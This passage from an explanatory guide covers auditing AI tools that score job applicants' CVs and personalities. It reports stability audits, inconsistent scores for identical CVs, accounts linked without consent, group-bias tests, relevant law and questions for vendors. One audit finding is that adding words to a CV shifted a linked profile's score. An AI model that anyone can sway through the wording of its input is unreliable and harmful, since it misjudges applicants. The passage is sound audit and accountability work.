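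1. For file format, they submitted the same CV to Crystal as a PDF and as plain text, and to Humantic AI as a PDF and as a Word document.
2. For an added link, they put the address of the person's LinkedIn profile at the top of the CV and left the rest unchanged.
3. For source, they compared scores from a person's CV with scores from the same person's LinkedIn profile.
4. For time, they submitted an identical CV twice in a row and again after 31 days. They also scored people's LinkedIn profiles a second time seven to ten months later, when some people had updated them.

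The researchers measured stability in two ways. Following a standard textbook, they required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores for decisions about individuals, and preferred 0.95. They also tested whether scores rose or fell overall. If adding a link raised everyone's extraversion score by one point, the correlation would be 1, but applicants who left out the link would be at a disadvantage.

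The table gives the correlations for the least and most stable traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn address added to CV | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 |
| Same CV, 31 days later | No change | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

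The 0.90 threshold is too strict for the last row. Good questionnaires reach only about 0.80 after two months, people had edited their profiles, and the companies may have changed their models. The threshold is too lenient for file format, because the words are the same and the score shouldn't change. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.822 means that about one person in five moves to the other side of the median when a PDF is converted to plain text.

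Crystal's disagreement between sources is harder to excuse. The researchers scored each person's CV and LinkedIn profile on the same day, so a software update can't explain the difference. If the dominance scores from each source placed people in the correct half, high or low, 80% of the time, each set would correlate with true dominance at 0.81. If their errors were unrelated, the two sets would correlate with each other at about 0.81², or 0.65. The actual correlation was 0.233. Crystal's median scores hardly changed between tests, so an employer who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

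For Humantic AI, the fairest comparison of sources covers only the 27 people whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn. In a group that small, correlations between −0.310 and 0.297 are consistent with no relation. The scores for CVs with and without a link came from runs about four months apart, but the delay is unlikely to explain correlations as low as 0.077, since identical CVs got very similar scores after a month.

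The researchers found a better explanation. When a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI's software permanently linked the two and took its information from LinkedIn. When the researchers then submitted a document that was blank except for the email address, they got the same personality profile. In one case, the software wrongly linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a referee the participant had listed. Text in a CV could also affect the linked profile, whose score changed after the researchers submitted a CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Humantic AI's website had an opt-out form, but it didn't appear to work.

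A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate. They declined to stay independent, so they had no access to the company's data and models. The audit is now about five years old, and both products have changed, so its correlations may not apply to the current versions. The method is still applicable, and the researchers have published their code. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) describes the general procedure.

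### Identical CVs with different scores

More recent tests show that the problem persists, although they concern CV scoring in general and not personality. In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, whose software scores how well an applicant matches a job. According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members each wrote a plain CV, created ten identical job listings and applied to all ten, one for a legal job and the other for a technical one.

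Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that identical CVs scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 on Talenteria. When the testers then set the platform to reject anyone below 6, some copies of the same legal CV fell below that cutoff. The filter rejected two copies of the technical CV that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. On Manatal, one CV scored 55% on one submission and 78% on another. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, the same scripted answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

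An employer can turn such a test into an estimate of reliability. If s is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one CV, and S is the standard deviation across different applicants, then

reliability is at most 1 − s²/S²

When ten scores span 1.73 points, their standard deviation, s, is probably about 0.56. Reliability is then at most 0.86 if applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at most 0.69 if they have a standard deviation of 1.0. Differences between pieces of writing by the same person would lower reliability further.

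Both platforms also favoured CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement, even though these had unfilled placeholders in place of a degree. There was only one pair of CVs for each job, so it is hard to know how general this result is. Keywords matching the advertisement are a likely cause, and a personality tool that searches for words such as "organised" would have the same weakness.

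Manatal did not reply to Privacy International. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged "some variability", and pointed out that human reviewers also judge the same CV differently. It said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to the GPT-5 family, based its scoring more closely on each job's requirements, and let recruiters override the score. It denied intentionally favouring AI-written CVs, but accepted that a CV tailored to the advertisement may score higher. These changes may well have helped, but Talenteria gave no new figures for how much scores for identical CVs vary.

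Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month. If a vendor of personality scores did the same, it would be on its twelfth version by the time a year-long validation study ended. The study would be useful only if the vendor kept the old version running, or rescored a fixed set of texts after every update and showed that people kept their ranks.

### Comparing groups

A stable score can still disadvantage a group of applicants. The usual first check in the United States is the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. If a tool passes 60 of 120 men (50%) and 28 of 80 women (35%), the ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, which is below the threshold.

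The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. If 6 of 12 men and 3 of 8 women pass, it is 0.75, but if one more woman passed, it would be 1. A significance test helps with larger numbers. In the example with 200 applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points is about 2.1 standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in 27.

The ratio also depends on the cutoff. Take two equally large groups whose average scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations:

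| Share of all applicants who pass | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 0.59 |

A vendor can therefore report a ratio of 0.90 for a lenient cutoff, while an employer who shortlists the top tenth of candidates gets 0.59. Crystal's signals could produce such a gap. Most nannies and nurses are women, so a tool that uses these job titles as evidence of steadiness and "president" as evidence of dominance will probably give men higher dominance scores. An employer who selects for dominance would then shortlist fewer women.

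Equal selection rates don't prove that a tool works equally well for everyone. To find that out, an evaluator needs an independent measure, such as a questionnaire, and has to compare errors. In this invented example, half of each group is high on the questionnaire:

| | First-language writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| High on the questionnaire, labelled high | 65 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
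| Low on the questionnaire, labelled high | 35 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 52% |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 1, but its predictions for second-language writers are barely better than chance. It rejects conscientious second-language writers far more often than conscientious first-language writers. To look for the cause, an evaluator can add grammatical mistakes typical of second-language writers to fifty letters and rescore them. Because the content is the same, any drop in the conscientiousness score comes from the grammar. Rhea and colleagues compared the stability of scores for such groups. Humantic AI's extraversion scores, measured 31 days apart, correlated at 0.934 for the 33 non-native speakers and 0.962 for all participants, a small difference that may be due to chance.

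Ratios work badly for disabled applicants because many don't disclose a disability, and an average over people with dyslexia, depression and hearing loss would hide the results for each group. Paired texts are more informative here too. The evaluator can add spelling mistakes typical of dyslexia to a letter, or a year's gap for medical treatment to a CV, and check whether the scores change. If a tool scores speech, the testers need to include people who stammer. The employer also needs another way to assess applicants the tool can't assess fairly.

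### What the law requires

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act forbids a selection method that has an adverse impact by race, sex, religion or national origin unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule and explain how to provide that evidence. Under the Guidelines, employers can't rely on a test's reputation, promotional material or testimonials in place of evidence. They also can't justify a personality measure merely by arguing that its content resembles the job, so in practice they need a study linking scores to performance.

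In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases (the legal term for liability based on adverse impact) and to identify rules for amendment or repeal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act at work, then stepped back from such cases, and that was still the federal position in 2026. The order can't repeal an Act of Congress, so applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The Act also forbids different cutoffs for different races or sexes, so an employer can't use them to correct a biased score.

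The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts both tests that screen out disabled people and medical examinations before a job offer. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness, was a medical examination. An ordinary conscientiousness score does not raise the same concern, but a vendor that markets its neuroticism score as a sign of depression or anxiety would invite the argument that its test is also a medical examination.

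New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test a tool for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares sexes and racial or ethnic groups, but not age groups or disabled applicants. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. In the example above, the ratio of these shares is 0.79, and the audit would give that figure even if the employer shortlisted only the top tenth, where the ratio is 0.59. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that a personality score measures personality.

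The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The payroll company ADP argues in its *Profile Relevance FAQ* (2026) that its candidate-rating tool isn't covered when employers use it as intended, because the tool has no cutoff and leaves every candidate visible. That may be correct, but a recruiter with 400 applications may never look at the lowest-rated candidates.

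The European Union's AI Act classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. The Act allows exceptions for minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people, so a tool that infers applicants' personalities is almost certainly high-risk. Vendors will have to document their data and testing, state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, according to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026).

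EU data protection law already applies to these tools. It defines profiling to include predicting a person's reliability, behaviour or performance at work, and restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. The restriction may therefore apply even if a vendor states that "a human makes the final decision". Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that Europe's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement in 2027.

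Two pending American cases may decide how much responsibility vendors share with employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, a job seeker alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He says some applications required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, which could put people with anxiety or depression at a disadvantage. The EEOC argued that Workday could be liable as an employment agency. In 2024 the judge rejected that theory but let the case proceed because Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday denies discriminating, and the court has not ruled on whether it did.

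The case against Eightfold, filed in California in January 2026, concerns secrecy more than bias. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's reports on applicants are consumer reports, like credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines these to include information about a person's "character" and "personal characteristics", which would seem to describe a personality score. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could be entitled to see such reports and dispute mistakes. SquarePeg's *The Eightfold Lawsuit and the Case for Glassbox AI* states that Eightfold's public materials mention predicted personality traits, but SquarePeg also sells hiring software and has an interest in the comparison. Eightfold says that it uses data from candidates and customers and doesn't scrape social media.

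### Questions for the vendor

Suppose the vendor with the invented claim, "high conscientiousness, 90% accurate", now comes to a sales meeting. The employer could ask the following questions.

| Question | An answer that would satisfy |
|---|---|
| 90% of what? | The share of people whom the tool put in the same half as a named, full-length questionnaire. Users' ratings of their own profiles don't count. |
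| How many people were "high", and what is the correlation? | Half, and a correlation with its confidence interval. A figure of 0.35 would be more believable than 0.95. |
| Who were the test subjects? | Several hundred people like our applicants, none of whom contributed text to training or to the choice of settings. |
| What did they write? | The same kind of text that you will score for us, including text polished with an AI assistant, and with nothing in it that states the answer. |
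| Does the same text always get the same score? | Yes, in any file format and on any day. Two separate texts by one person correlate at 0.80 or more. |
| Whose information do you use? | Only what the applicant submitted for this job. We don't link accounts, and applicants can see, correct and delete their data. |
| What remains after you account for age, gender and occupation? | Here is the correlation within each group, including among people who do the same job. |
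| Does the score predict performance? | We scored real applicants, hid the scores from the employer and compared them with later performance. Here is what they added to a structured interview. |
| Who loses out at our cutoff? | Here are selection rates and error rates by group at that cutoff, with the number of people in each, and results for second-language writers. |
| What happens to applicants with little text, or with a disability that affects their writing? | They get no score rather than an average one, and you can assess them in another way without penalty. |
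| What happens when you update the model? | We tell you beforehand, rescore a fixed set of texts and let you keep the old version until you have seen the results. |
| May we test it ourselves? | Yes. Bring 200 people who have filled in a questionnaire, and keep the results whatever they are. |
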